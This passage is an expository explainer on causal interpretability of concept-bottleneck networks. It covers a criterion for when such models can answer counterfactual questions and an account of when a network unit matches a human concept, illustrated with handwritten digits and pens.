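Both worlds produce the same pictures in the same proportions. Even assigning pens at random wouldn't distinguish the two worlds, because nobody can write the very same digit with both pens.

In *From Black-box to Causal-box* (May 2025), Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim turned this problem into a general criterion. They call a type of model causally interpretable for a question if any two models of that type that agree on all observed data must also give the same answer to the question. Their example has smiling in place of the pen and high cheekbones in place of the blot. They proved that a concept network meets this criterion for a question about one feature exactly when that feature doesn't affect any other feature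 the network uses.

Our network fails because it uses blots, which depend on the pen. A network that used only stroke width and the top bar would pass, since the pen doesn't affect whether a digit has a bar. To answer the question, we would estimate the other features from the picture, replace "thick" with "fine", and run the last step:

P(answer with a fine pen | picture) = Σ_t P(answer | fine, t) × P(t | picture)

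Here t stands for the values of the other features the network uses. An ordinary network that works directly from pixels never passes, because every feature visible in a picture affects its pixels.

The criterion creates a trade-off with accuracy, because a network that has to answer more counterfactual questions can use fewer features. Any list of questions allows a single largest set of features. Hwang and colleagues tested this on images of coloured digits with a bar at the top, where the digit affected the bar. The most accurate network used digit, colour and bar, but its estimates were badly wrong for questions about changing the digit. The network that used only digit and colour was less accurate but estimated those effects correctly. All the networks were right about changing the colour, which affected neither of the other features.

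The result concerns what people can work out from existing data. They can still set a concept value and observe exactly how the network responds, or show the network a new picture. The result also doesn't discover causes, since someone has to know already which features the pen affects. The loss of accuracy may be smaller than it looks, because a feature that helps on the original collection can become harmful when the pens change.

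### When a unit matches a person's concept

This assumes that a unit called "stroke width" stands for what a person means by stroke width. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives a causal account of when it does. It describes a picture as the product of several properties, such as stroke width and digit, which may share a common cause such as the writer. Two properties can therefore be correlated even though changing one would not change the other.

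As with GlanceNets, their first requirement is that a unit should respond to only one of these properties. The test holds that property fixed and forcibly changes the others. Suppose the unit's value is w + 0.2b, where w is 1 for a thick stroke and b is 1 for a top bar. If we make every stroke thick without changing which digits people write, half of the digits still have a bar and the unit averages 1.1. If we then make every digit a 7, it averages 1.2. The average would not have changed for a unit that responded only to width, so this one fails by 0.1. If we had instead selected the thick digits from the collection, the first average would have been 1.18, because 90% of them are 7s, and the difference would have been only 0.02.

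In these terms, leakage between concepts is a failure to keep properties separate. But alignment, Marconato and colleagues' term for a match between a unit and a person's concept, requires more than separation. A unit could depend only on stroke width and still give 0.2 for thin strokes, 0.9 for medium ones and 0.5 for thick ones, which a person would find hard to read as width. Alignment also depends on the person. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which means nothing to most patients.

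People's concepts can also affect each other, as when someone expects a thick pen to leave more blots. Here the account draws on causal abstraction, with the person's concepts in place of the diagram. Changing the pen in the picture should change the network's units for width and blots in the way the person expects.

Comparing a unit with human labels on ordinary pictures can't establish such a match. In the two writers' collection, a unit that detected only the top bar would agree with the label "thick stroke" 90% of the time. To find out what the unit detects, a researcher would have to test it on equal numbers of fine-pen and thick-pen 7s, and do the same with the 1s.
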